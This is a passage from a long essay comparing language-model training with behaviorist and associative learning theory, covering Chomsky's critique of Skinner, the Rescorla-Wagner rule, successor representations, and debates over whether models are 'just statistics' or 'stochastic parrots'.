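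Later studies have produced conflicting results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final training error of 0.83 for a small version of GPT-2 on natural language, against 1.81 on a reversed version and 1.63 on one with an altered rule for negation. If the error is measured in natural logarithms, the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about 44% on natural language, 16% on the reversed version and 20% on the one with altered negation. These differences are large, but the researchers trained only one network for each version. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), by contrast, found that language models did equally well on scientific text read forward and backward. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv and colleagues (2025) compared several languages with impossible variants of each. They found no stable boundary between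 possible and impossible languages, and the networks often did better on the impossible variant.

On this evidence, language models do learn some languages more easily than others, contrary to the essay, but the easier languages are not reliably the possible ones. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) recommends comparing closely matched pairs of languages to find out what makes one harder than the other. It also notes that the equivalent experiment on children, exposing them only to an impossible language, would be unethical.

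The evidence about people is also limited. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, whose subjects learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Their brain activity did differ, which Bolhuis and colleagues cite as evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of rule differently. But if easily learning an impossible language showed that a learner has no grammar, these people would have none either. Ease of learning alone cannot establish the difference that Chomsky needs, so researchers also have to compare what happens inside brains and networks.

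### Do language models vindicate Skinner?

The preprint *Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?* gives two reasons to think they do: language models show that experience is enough to learn a language, and reinforcement plays a crucial part in their learning.

The first reason is evidence against a strong form of Chomsky's third claim, but it does not favor Skinner in particular. Associationists explained thought through experience long before Skinner, and Piantadosi makes the same case without relying on his theory.

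The second reason fits poorly with the order of training. Reinforcement learning comes after next-token training, and GPT-2, which had only next-token training, still learned a good deal about agreement. If language models are relevant at all to Skinner's claim that people learn to speak only through reinforcement, they are a counterexample, since they learn much of their grammar without it. Calling every correction during next-token training a reinforcement would be the loose use of the term that Chomsky objected to. The preprint has a better case for conversation, because reinforcement learning does a lot to make a text predictor useful in dialogue.

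Sripada and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same conversational skill. They argue that language models provide the first workable scientific account of how people can speak in ways that suit the situation without being controlled by stimuli. Chomsky had long held that people do this, and he came to think that science might never explain how. Sripada and colleagues attribute the ability to the millions of features a network can represent, its sensitivity to context, its step-by-step generation of text, and reinforcement learning.

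Chomsky held that behavior depends on present and past inputs, but in a more complicated way than Skinner thought. A language model's output depends on its prompt and its training, which may look like stimulus control. But that dependence involves billions of learned weights, and nobody can work out the model's answer to a new question from a list of its past rewards.

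## Associative learning theory after behaviorism

Researchers continued to study associative learning after stimulus-response theory lost its dominance in psychology. The field's most influential theory appeared in 1972, and its learning rule closely resembles the one developers use to train language models.

### When behaviorism declined

Historians usually date behaviorism's decline from the late 1950s. In *The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism*, Braat, Engelen and colleagues (2020) checked this against citations in 119,278 articles published between 1920 and 1970. They grouped psychologists who were often cited together and looked for the groups that contained the well-known behaviorists. Behaviorists never made up more than 28% of the most-cited authors in any decade, and they were never the largest group. Their share was the same in the 1960s as in the 1940s. Behaviorism may have dominated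 the study of learning, but it probably did not dominate psychology as a whole, where research on intelligence and personality drew more citations.

*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) covers 332,498 articles and runs to 1990. The ranges below come from repeating the analysis with different numbers of authors.

| Period | Citations to behaviorists | Citations to cognitive psychologists |
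|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

Cognitive psychology first appeared as a separate group in the early 1960s. For about a decade it grew mainly by displacing psychoanalysis and mental testing, while behaviorism held steady.

Other measures give different dates. According to *Psychological Science at the Crossroads* (American Scientist, 1998), cognitive psychology overtook behaviorism around 1971 in the subject matter of articles and dissertations, but only around 1979 in citations. Friman and colleagues (1993) found no downward trend in citations to the leading behavioral journals between 1979 and 1988. Behaviorism's share of citations could still have fallen if citations to the rest of the literature grew faster.

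Whichever of these dates is right, the decline came long after Tolman's experiments and at least a decade after Chomsky's review. Radick argues that in the mid-1950s Chomsky himself still considered behaviorism sensible and compatible with his own analysis of grammar, and that he changed his mind between the summer of 1956 and the autumn of 1958.

Some historians doubt that there was a revolution. Leahey (1992), in *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, points out that behaviorists had never agreed on basic questions, such as whether to allow hidden variables, so there was no orthodoxy to overthrow. He also found that psychologists who took part in the change recalled no experimental result that behaviorists had been unable to explain. Many early cognitive psychologists came from a branch of stimulus-response theory that already placed chains of hidden responses between stimulus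 and behavior. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962, and one participant remembered that "everybody toted around their little copy" of it. In Leahey's view, people began to talk of a revolution in psychology only after Kuhn's book came out.

An article in The Psychologist replies to a similar argument by Sandy Hobbs. It objects that correcting a mistranslation is very different from denying that a complex social movement existed, and that a yes-or-no question about whether there was a revolution is too simple. The citation counts support part of each view, since cognitive psychology grew quickly but did not immediately displace its rival. They don't show whether stimulus-response theory was wrong, partly because they include citations by an author's critics.

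The counts also group stimulus-response theory with associative learning. One of the most-cited "behaviorists" of the late 1980s was Robert Rescorla, whose work had helped replace stimulus-response theory with a different account of association. While the behaviorist share was shrinking, citations of the theory he published with Allan Wagner in 1972 rose from more than 330 in 1981–85 to more than 480 in 1995–99, according to *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001).

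### Links between events

Since about 1970, theories of associative learning have concentrated on links between stimuli. Pearce and Bouton give a practical reason for the change. In Pavlovian conditioning, the experimenter controls when a tone sounds and when food follows it, whereas a rat that presses a lever for food controls when each learning trial happens. Pavlovian experiments showed that the tone can activate a memory of the food.

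In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported similar evidence from lever pressing. Rats pressed a lever less often after the food they had earned with it was paired with illness, even though the illness occurred away from the lever and no food came during the test. The illness should not have weakened a bare connection between the sight of the lever and the pressing movement, so the rats must have learned something about which food the lever produced. However, Pearce and Bouton cite both Dickinson and Rescorla for the view that stimulus-response connections still play a role.

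The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes how the link between a stimulus A, such as a tone, and an outcome, such as food, changes on one trial:

ΔV_A = αβ(λ − V_T)

V_A is the strength of the link, and ΔV_A is the change in it. λ is the strength that learning approaches. It is larger for a larger outcome and zero when there is no outcome. V_T is the total strength of all the stimuli present. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1, where α depends on how noticeable the stimulus is and β depends on the type of outcome. The part in brackets is the difference between the outcome and what the stimuli together led the animal to expect.

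Suppose αβ is 0.2 and λ is 1. On the first pairing of tone and food, the gap is 1, so the link grows from 0 to 0.2. On the second, the gap is 0.8, so the link grows by 0.16, to 0.36. Learning slows as the food becomes less surprising.

In earlier theories, the gap for each stimulus depended only on that stimulus's own strength. Adding the strengths together explains an effect called blocking. Leon Kamin gave rats shocks after stimulus A, then gave the same shocks after A and a new stimulus B together. The rats learned very little about B, although a shock followed it every time. If A's strength has already reached 0.9, the gap is only 0.1, so B gains 0.02 on its first trial. Without the earlier training, B would have gained 0.2. Frequent pairing is not enough for learning if the outcome is already expected.

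Strengths can also become negative. If food follows A alone but not A and B together, the rule gives B a negative strength. B should then weaken responses to other signals for food, and experiments confirmed that it does.

The rule also has well-known failures. If an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it later learns more slowly that the tone signals food. The rule does not predict this, because the animal expected nothing and nothing happened, so there was no gap between expectation and outcome to drive learning. In 1981 Wagner proposed that the animal associates the tone with the place where it heard it, and that a tone is harder to learn about when it is expected. This predicts a weaker slowdown in a new place, which several experiments found. It also predicts that spending time in the old place without the tone will weaken the slowdown, but tests of this had mixed results.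 Wagner's theory was longer than the original, but the extension was productive because it made new predictions as well as explaining the slowdown.

Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes the rule so that any stimulus can be linked to any other, not just to food or shock, and defines the expectation of an event as the sum of the links to it from the stimuli present. This gives Tolman's "expectation" a precise definition in an associative theory, but Guthrie's complaint still applies because the rule does not explain how an expectation leads to action.

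### The same gap in next-token training

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The error for each token is

predicted probability − actual outcome

where the outcome is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. This follows from measuring the model's total error by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. The expression is the amount by which that total error would grow for each small increase in the token's score. Training therefore moves each score in the opposite direction.

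Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.1, and the text continues with "sofa". The errors are 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1. If we could change the scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.2, they would fall by 0.12 for "mat", rise by 0.14 for "sofa" and fall by 0.02 for "moon". The new probabilities would be about 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the rule used to train language models both reduce the gap between expectation and outcome, and both make little change when the outcome was expected. But the Rescorla-Wagner rule adjusts one direct link between each stimulus and the outcome, while training a language model adjusts weights that mostly lie in hidden layers between the input and the model's scores. These layers can represent things that a list of direct links cannot.

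### Rewarding A and B, but not both

Suppose food follows a tone or a light presented alone, but not the two together. Animals can learn to respond to each one alone and not to the pair. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this behavior if the tone and light are its only stimuli. *The Rescorla-Wagner Model*, a set of teaching notes, explains that the rule calculates the strength of a pair by adding the strengths of its parts. The tone and light would each need a strength of 1, which would give the pair a strength of 2 when it should be 0.

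If the three kinds of trial are equally common and the learning rates are equal and small, A and B each settle near 1/3. The animal would then respond twice as strongly to the pair as to either stimulus alone, the reverse of what it should learn.

We can solve the problem by adding a unit, C, that is active only when A and B occur together. With strengths of 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C, all three predictions are correct.

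| Trial | Correct prediction | A and B only | With C added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The same learning rule can produce these strengths. If A and B start at 1 and C at 0, the first trial with the pair has a gap of −2, and all three strengths fall by 0.4. Later trials with A or B alone raise A and B back toward 1. C is absent from those trials, so it does not recover, and it keeps falling on trials with the pair until it reaches −2.

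English verb agreement has the same pattern. "The dogs bark" has an *-s* on the noun and "The dog barks" has one on the verb, and both are correct, but "The dogs barks", with both, is not. A program that added up a separate score for each *-s* would rate the incorrect sentence highest, so it needs something that responds to the combination.

In this example, we chose the extra unit ourselves after seeing what the simpler version got wrong. Adding a unit for every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 stimuli have more than a million combinations of two or more. Theorists of animal learning disagree about whether animals learn about the separate elements of a combination or about the combination as a whole.

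A network with a hidden layer can learn which combinations matter. Suppose a hidden unit adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If A and B are 1 when present and 0 when absent, the unit outputs 1 for the pair and 0 for either one alone, just like C. Without the cutoff at zero, the hidden unit would only compute another sum, and a sum of sums has the same limitation as a single sum.

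The training program sets these weights by calculating how a small change in each one, including those in the hidden layer, would affect the final error, and then changing them to reduce it. In a small network this usually produces a unit or group of units that detects the pair, although training sometimes gets stuck on a worse solution.

The learning rule is defined in terms of errors and weights, with no terms for tones, lights or plural nouns. Whether a unit comes to detect a combination depends on the data and the network's design. We therefore cannot infer from a simple learning rule that the trained network contains only simple links.

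### Maps made of predictions

Reinforcement learning programs use the same kind of rule for rewards. *Models of Learning*, an online tutorial, applies it to slot machines. Suppose a player values a machine at 0.5, the machine pays 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The value rises by 0.2 times the gap of 0.5, to 0.6. A program that stores such a value for each turn in a maze behaves much like a stimulus-response learner. If the food moves, the program has to try the turns again to learn their new values.

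In 1993 Peter Dayan described a program that learns what is now called the successor representation. For each place, the program stores the expected number of visits to every other place, with later visits counting for less. It learns these numbers by reducing the gap between the expected visits and those that follow. To calculate the value of a place, it multiplies the expected visits to each destination by the reward there and adds up the results.

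This explains how an animal could pass Spence and Lippitt's test, in which rats explored a maze with food on the left and water on the right when they wanted neither. Suppose each box is one step beyond its arm, and each step of delay multiplies a visit's weight by 0.9. The program learns that the left arm leads to 0.9 expected visits to the food box and none to the water box. While neither box is rewarding, both arms have a value of zero. When the animal becomes hungry, the food box gets a reward of 1, and the left arm is immediately worth 0.9 without any new training in which way to turn. If the animal becomes thirsty instead, the same happens with the water box and the right arm.

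Such a program still has trouble with a blocked path, because its numbers record where its usual routes led before the barrier was there. A third kind of program, called model-based, learns where each move leads and searches those links for a route, similar to the map and search procedure in the earlier grid example.

| What the program learns | When the reward changes | When a path is blocked |
|---|---|---|
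| The value of each turn | Needs more trials | Needs more trials |
| Expected visits to each place | Adjusts immediately | Needs more trials |
| Where each move leads, with a search | Adjusts immediately | Finds another known route |

The table applies when the program has already received information about the change. None of these programs would take a new shortcut unless it also had information about distance and direction. Dudchenko and Grieves's rats took only shortcuts they had already explored, so they behaved more like one of these programs than like an animal with a full map.

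All three programs can learn by reducing errors in their predictions, but only the first is close to a stimulus-response account. Asking whether an animal uses association *or* a map therefore makes little sense, since associations between places can be part of a map. Rescorla, in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988), already described conditioning as "the learning of relations among events", which lets an animal represent its environment. Millière and Buckner make a related point about language models, noting that many empiricist philosophers thought flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence.

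Abramson complains that psychologists have no accepted criterion for deciding which behavior is cognitive, and that textbook definitions of cognition cover nearly everything. The term "associative" can become just as broad. If it includes any system that learns connections, we can predict almost nothing about what a language model will do from knowing that it is associative. We also have to specify what is connected to what and how the model uses those connections.

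### Reward as a recorded number

Chomsky objected that Skinner often identified a reinforcement only by the behavior it was supposed to explain. This objection does not apply to the reinforcement learning stage of language model training, where a program calculates a numerical reward for an answer before any weights change. We can record the reward, then check after the weights change whether the model has become more likely to give that answer. The answer might not become more likely, for instance if weight changes made for other answers cancel out the effect.

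The scores also make some explanations of a model's habits testable. If someone claims that a model gives long answers because training rewarded length, anyone with the training records can check whether longer answers received higher scores.

We can't tell from a score which property of an answer the training strengthened. An answer that scored well may have been correct, long and polite, so the model might learn any of the three. The same difficulty arises with the viewer who might say "Dutch" or "Tilted" about one painting, and in both cases researchers can address it by varying one property at a time. They could train one copy of the model with scores that favor correct answers regardless of length and another with scores that favor long answers regardless of correctness, then compare how the two answer new questions.

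## Three meanings of "just statistics"

People use "just statistics" for at least three different claims about language models. This makes it harder to check than an explanation that depends on what a program rewarded, which anyone with the training records can check.

The frequency claim is that a model continues a text with whatever most often followed the same or very similar wording in its training text. The association claim is that a model computes its output from associations stored in its weights, regardless of what those associations link. The construction claim is only that developers trained the model to predict tokens and that it produces them by matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers.

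These claims differ in what they predict. Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, asked ChatGPT which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or a pound of lead. ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, although a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds. The frequency claim predicts this mistake, since the question sounds so much like the familiar riddle, which compares a pound of each. The construction claim fits right and wrong answers equally well, because ChatGPT would have produced either by matrix multiplication. The association claim predicts nothing until we know whether the model's weights link the words of the riddle to "the same", or link units to amounts that the model can compare.

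| Claim | What it predicts | What it rules out | Does it conflict with saying that the model knows or reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Answers that follow familiar wording, even when a small change makes them wrong | Reliable success where familiar wording points to a wrong answer | With reasoning, yes; with knowing a memorized fact, less clearly |
| Association | Little, until someone specifies what the associations link | Systems that run on hand-written rules | Only if the associations link nothing but wording |
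| Construction | Almost nothing about abilities | Other ways of building and running a system | No |

Chomsky's dilemma about Skinner's terms also applies to "just statistics." As a frequency claim, the phrase is informative but may be false. Researchers can test it by comparing a model's output with its training text, and GPT-2's choice of verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is already hard to explain by counts of the last few words. The construction claim is true of a model's base training, but it is compatible with almost any ability. Someone who defends the phrase by describing how developers build models, and then concludes that a model can only follow familiar wording, has switched from the construction claim to the frequency claim.

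### Roitblat's argument from the fall of behaviorism

Roitblat begins with the dispute between Chomsky and Skinner. Psychologists at the time could observe what people said but not the mechanism that produced it, so they had to ask whether the behavior required cognitive processes. By contrast, Roitblat argues, we know a language model's mechanism because people built it. He writes that the models contain "only the relationships between stimuli and responses, aggregated over many instances." Since this mechanism is enough to produce fluent language, he sees fluent language as no reason to assume anything deeper. He concludes that anyone who thinks a model has cognitive processes needs "extraordinary evidence."

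He thinks a computer could understand if it connected words to concepts that are separate from the statistics of language. These concepts would work like small theories that explain and predict things.

Some of this is clearly right. A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training data, just as a lawyer may pass the bar exam by memorizing answers instead of studying law. Roitblat also warns against defining reasoning as a good score on reasoning tests and then citing reasoning to explain the score. That would be as circular as the law of effect becomes under Skinner's definition of reinforcement, and the remedy is the same. Someone who infers from one task that a model reasons should predict how it will do on a different one.

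The premise that we know the mechanism to be a stimulus-response one is true on Roitblat's definitions, but it doesn't rule out much. He treats the whole context as the stimulus and the next token as the response, suggests thinking of the network's layers as internal stimulus-response connections, and counts any adjustment that makes a word more probable as reinforcement. The model-based maze program, which learns where each move leads and searches for a route, also uses learned numbers to turn inputs into responses. A network with an internal map could meet the definitions as easily as one with a list of habits.

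Roitblat's conclusion would follow if we knew that language models had only a list of habits. At one point he makes a claim of this kind, writing that "Each context-token association has to be learned independently." This claim is testable and appears to be false. The networks that Ahuja and colleagues trained chose the right verb in a type of sentence that was missing from their training text. Roitblat allows that models generalize somewhat to similar contexts, but if they do, the associations are not independent, and he needs to specify which contexts count as similar.

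### Functions of tokens

Roitblat's second argument that the mechanism excludes cognition is that a model contains only tokens and "mathematical functions of tokens", so it cannot represent whether a statement is true, hypothetical or contrary to fact. The token "purple" is neither true nor false, and the truth of "The sky is purple" does not follow from how often its words occur together.

But "mathematical functions of tokens" is a very broad category. A function that assigns 1 to "17 + 25 = 42" and 0 to "17 + 25 = 43" is a function of tokens, and it tracks whether the equation is true. A pocket calculator computes a function of its keystrokes. The category includes anything a reader could work out from the text alone, but excludes facts that the text leaves open, such as whether a painting nobody has described is Dutch or, in Roitblat's example, by Caravaggio.

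He supports the argument by pointing out that methods such as singular value decomposition, which summarizes a table of word counts, only apply linear transformations to the table. This limits those methods, but language models are nonlinear, so they can detect combinations of inputs, as the small network did with the tone and the light.

A commenter on Roitblat's essay asked Google's Gemini Flash to suppose that human blood was blue and that air scattered long wavelengths of light most, and then asked whether "Blood Moon" would still be a sensible name for the Moon during an eclipse. In reality, air scatters blue light most, so the light that reaches the eclipsed Moon is mainly red. Under the supposed conditions it would be mainly blue, like the blood, so the name would still fit. Gemini gave this answer. The commenter acknowledged that someone might already have written the same question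 and answer, and even if not, one success is weak evidence. But a model that couldn't separate the supposition from the facts would probably have described a red moon.

### What we know when we know how a model was built

The developers know the network's design, the training text and the rule that adjusts the weights. They can know all this without knowing what the trained network does with an input, such as how it adds two numbers.

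There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose we train two copies of a network on the sums of 3,000 of these pairs until neither makes a mistake. One copy might have stored the 3,000 sums, while the other might have learned to add. They have the same design and training goal, and they give the same answers on every training example, but they differ on the other 7,000 pairs. We need to test a network on some of those pairs or examine its weights to find out which kind it is.

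Someone who has the weights can also predict a model's answer to any question by running the model. The prediction is exact, apart from the randomness in picking tokens, but it only shows the behavior early and doesn't explain it. Watching a rat's identical twin run the maze first would give us the same kind of prediction, and we still wouldn't know why either rat turned left.

Roitblat also uses evidence from errors, which is more relevant than the argument from design. He cites research on how models of different sizes add three-digit numbers. Smaller models often get only some of the digits right. For 123 + 456, which is 579, he says that partly correct answers such as 479 or 576 do not suggest knowledge of addition. But this problem requires no carrying, so a person who added column by column and slipped once would make mistakes like these. Problems with carrying would be a better test,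 because a slip in one column can then change the next.

His analysis of the feathers question is more convincing. He searched Google and found 4,750 results for one wording of the riddle that compares a pound of each, and 1,240 for another. He found only one result for the version he had asked, posted after ChatGPT's training. He concluded that the familiar wording, rather than the meaning of the words, had controlled the answer. But in the same reply ChatGPT gave the correct conversion, 2.20462 pounds to the kilogram. If it had then said that the feathers were heavier, we could have attributed that answer to web pages about unit conversion. Roitblat repeats Chomsky's objection that we know what controlled the response "Dutch" only after hearing it. The same objection applies to Roitblat's own explanation unless he specifies in advance which wording will control the answer.

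He could do so by asking about a ton of feathers and a pound of lead, then an ounce of feathers and a ton of lead. If the riddle's wording controls the answer, the model should keep answering "the same" however large the difference. This is a fair test of the frequency claim and places no special burden of proof on either side, since people who think a model reasons and people who think it follows wording both have to predict the answers in advance. Requiring such predictions is more reasonable for models than it was for rats, because full access to the weights lets either side look for further evidence inside the network.

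### The stochastic parrot

Roitblat hopes that research will move "past stochastic parrots". The expression comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about the harms of ever larger language models, including their environmental impact and the biases in their training text. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

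This sounds like the frequency claim, but the linguist Emily Bender's view is a version of the association claim. The paper also contrasts n-gram models with newer ones that take in much more text. In a 2024 interview, published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, Bender said that "stochastic" means randomized according to a probability distribution, so the model parrots its training data "but not verbatim". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) writes that statistical systems extract patterns from training data and apply them to inputs from outside it. She adds that the associations link only forms, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only the forms.

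The predictions of this claim are not obvious. According to the 2021 paper, language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form. When a model does well on a test designed to require understanding, the paper describes it as having cheated its way through. Unless someone specifies beforehand which tasks require meaning, a defender of the claim can respond to any success by saying that the task did not require meaning after all. The paper has better evidence in studies that removed superficial clues from such tests and showed that the models had been relying on them. These studies tested the claim, because the models could have passed the altered tests. But they date from 2021 or earlier, and researchers need to repeat them on newer models.

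Bender said in the interview that a model always works with "what's a likely next word", and that if the result is true or useful, "that's by chance". Taken literally, this implies that a model should get about a quarter of the answers right on a test with four options per question, but chatbots regularly do much better. Bender may mean that models are trained to produce likely text and that truth is a side effect. This describes base training reasonably well, but not reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions.

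She also told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to learn things that are not in its training data, because that would be "expecting magic". Whether this limits a model depends on what counts as in the data. The sum 417 + 386 may not appear in the training text, but thousands of other sums do, and together they contain enough information to work out how to add.

The 2021 paper makes a stronger claim about the models' history. It says their text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing ...". In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, Salvaggio (2026) points out that much of the text on the internet is people sharing thoughts with others, but replies on the paper's behalf that such text preserves the form of communication and not the writers'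 intentions. Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest of the three to accept, because companies now train models on people's judgments of the models' answers.

That kind of training favors models that track what readers want, since answers that readers prefer score higher. This does not establish that any model does so. But the absence of a listener from the original training data does not show that a model cannot track what readers want. The paper's argument has the same gap as Roitblat's, because both rest on an inference from what people gave a network to what it has learned.

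Some of the paper's defenders now use the metaphor to describe something other than a limit on ability. Salvaggio uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and "without accountability". The 2021 paper also mentions accountability and suggests asking whether a system, or the organization using it, answers for the truth of the output. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, argue that the important issue is now "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", rather than whether language models work. They want people to use the metaphor with "mechanistic precision". All this may be right whatever the models can do. A model that proves a theorem still can't take responsibility for a mistake in the proof, so a lack of accountability doesn't help us predict which theorems a model can prove.

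### Competing explanations

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes two requirements for using facts about a model's training or mechanism to dismiss a mental explanation of its behavior. Accepting the explanation based on those facts must require rejecting the mental one, and it must also be the better explanation.

The construction claim is usually compatible with the claim that a model reasons. Most people accept that a person can reach for a glass because of thirst and also because of activity in the nervous system. In the same way, a model could reason by multiplying matrices. A critic who disagrees has to explain why a model differs from a person in this respect. The goal of predicting the next token does not rule out reasoning either. To predict the token after "2 + 2 =", a model has to produce the right number, and to complete "All men are mortal,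 Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it has to produce the right conclusion. A model could complete these two famous examples from memory, but training text contains many less familiar ones, and learning to reason is one way to predict them.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why we should call a language model a next-token predictor rather than "just a number cruncher". If the reason is that it was trained to predict words, then its later training to give helpful answers is an equally good reason to call it a question answerer. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it for children. They say WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers have not redesigned it for that purpose.

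The comparison helps explain what a model is for, but not what it can do, since developers may train a model to give good medical advice and fail. The paper's more useful example is a pair of models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction doesn't explain why the first is good on pitchers and bad on whisking eggs. The paper attributes the difference to networks of associations that encode how words, sentences and topics fit together. It accepts that models rely on associations but denies that this justifies the word "just". Its evidence that the associations encode so much structure is weaker, and rests mostly on models taking many earlier tokens into account. A table of counts could in principle do that too, though it would be too large to fill.

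Mental explanations are often better at predicting behavior. In a Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model passes because it can work out what people believe, it should also pass tests about surprise parties and misplaced keys. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that matrix multiplication and next-token training give us no reason to expect this, and they compare these explanations to explaining all human behavior by matter in motion. They attribute the prediction that the model will fail a reworded test to the hypothesis that it matches superficial patterns, rather than to next-token training. Next-token training is consistent both with that hypothesis and with the hypothesis that the model can work out what people believe.

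This is right about the bare slogans, but facts about training and mechanism can be informative when they are specific. "Trained to predict tokens" explains the baseball model's ignorance of baking only if we add "in baseball articles". A model may also receive "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and not receive the letters individually. This explains why models have had trouble counting the *r*'s in the word, and it gives reason to expect trouble with the letters of other words too. Such details can also keep a mistake from counting against a mental explanation. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, a model that miscounts letters because it has no access to them may still be able to count.

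### Riddles and reports of experience

Sometimes an explanation from training does compete with a mental one and fits the evidence better. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to surgery, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models reliably gave this answer, which could be explained either by familiarity with the riddle or by an ability to work out the family relationships. Users then changed the story so that the mother died in the crash, or emphasized that the surgeon was a man, and models still answered that the surgeon was the mother. Familiarity with the riddle predicts this mistake, whereas a model that worked out the relationships would have avoided it.

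The result is evidence about how those models handled that riddle. It doesn't show that they couldn't reason at all, since people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

Reports of experience are different. Suppose a model writes that it feels lonely. Its training text includes many sentences in which people say they are lonely, so we would expect it to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, who reject most debunking arguments, accept that this explanation plausibly competes with the idea that the model has experiences. Both could be true, because a lonely model might have learned the same sentences. But if the report is about equally likely whether or not the model is lonely, it should not change our opinion.

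Correct answers to new problems are different, because imitating how people write is not enough to get them right. A model that had only learned how solutions to equations usually sound would produce plausible solutions with wrong numbers. A report of loneliness has no equivalent check, since it can perfectly match what people write and still be false. A model's description of its own methods has the same problem. If a model adds two numbers correctly and then writes that it carried the one, the correct sum is some evidence that it can add, but the description may only repeat the method taught in arithmetic textbooks.

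## How much of a model's output can be traced to word sequences and training text

The frequency claim is that a model continues a text with whatever most often followed similar wording in training. It is the version of "just statistics" that researchers can check by counting. Some fit rules based on word counts to a model's predictions, and others search the training text for what the model wrote.

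### Fitting n-gram rules to a model

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tried to match the predictions of small language models with a large family of n-gram rules. Suppose the last three tokens of a story are "the tired dog". One rule counts what followed exactly those three tokens in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog". A third lets any token fill the middle place, so it also counts what followed "the brown dog" and "the old dog". Each rule gives a token the probability

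(times the token followed the context) / (times anything followed the context)

If "the tired dog" occurs 20 times and "slept" comes next in 8 of them, the first rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.4.

There are 378 rules of this kind that use up to seven preceding tokens. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first. They did 79% of the time for a model trained on simple children's stories and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

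Some agreement is inevitable, because a rule and a model can both predict the right word. But the Wikipedia model's first choice was right only 55% of the time, so in at least roughly 13% of cases the model and the rule chose the same wrong word. In one children's story, "loved to" was followed by "climb", but both the model and the rule predicted "play". Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct predictions that a model has learned the counts.

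However, Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, much as Skinner explained "Dutch" by picking a property of the painting after hearing the remark. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the results descriptions, not explanations, because they don't let us predict which rule will fit. One rule in the study needed no such choice because it always used the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurred in the training text. It matched the two models' predictions only 57% and 44% of the time. Some of the other rules may be better than this one, but unless we can choose among them in advance, we can't tell how much of their success comes from hindsight.

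Michaelov, Levy and Bergen avoided this problem in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) by using one formula for every word. The formula estimates the log probability a model gives a word from three measurements: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. They fitted one set of weights for these measurements at each stage of a model's training, and the weights worked about as well on words left out of the fitting. None of the test sentences occurred in the models' training text.

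Early in training, the formula accounted for 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions. That share then fell sharply but remained at least half, even in a model with 12 billion weights. It fell most in the largest models, which by then already outperformed the smaller ones on standard tests. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a similar trend. The correlation between a model's predictions and 5-gram scores was 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

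Half the variation is a lot for three simple measurements to explain, but it doesn't show that the models use them to predict. Common words and phrases turn up more often, so anything that predicts text well, including a person who understands it, will make predictions that partly match the counts.

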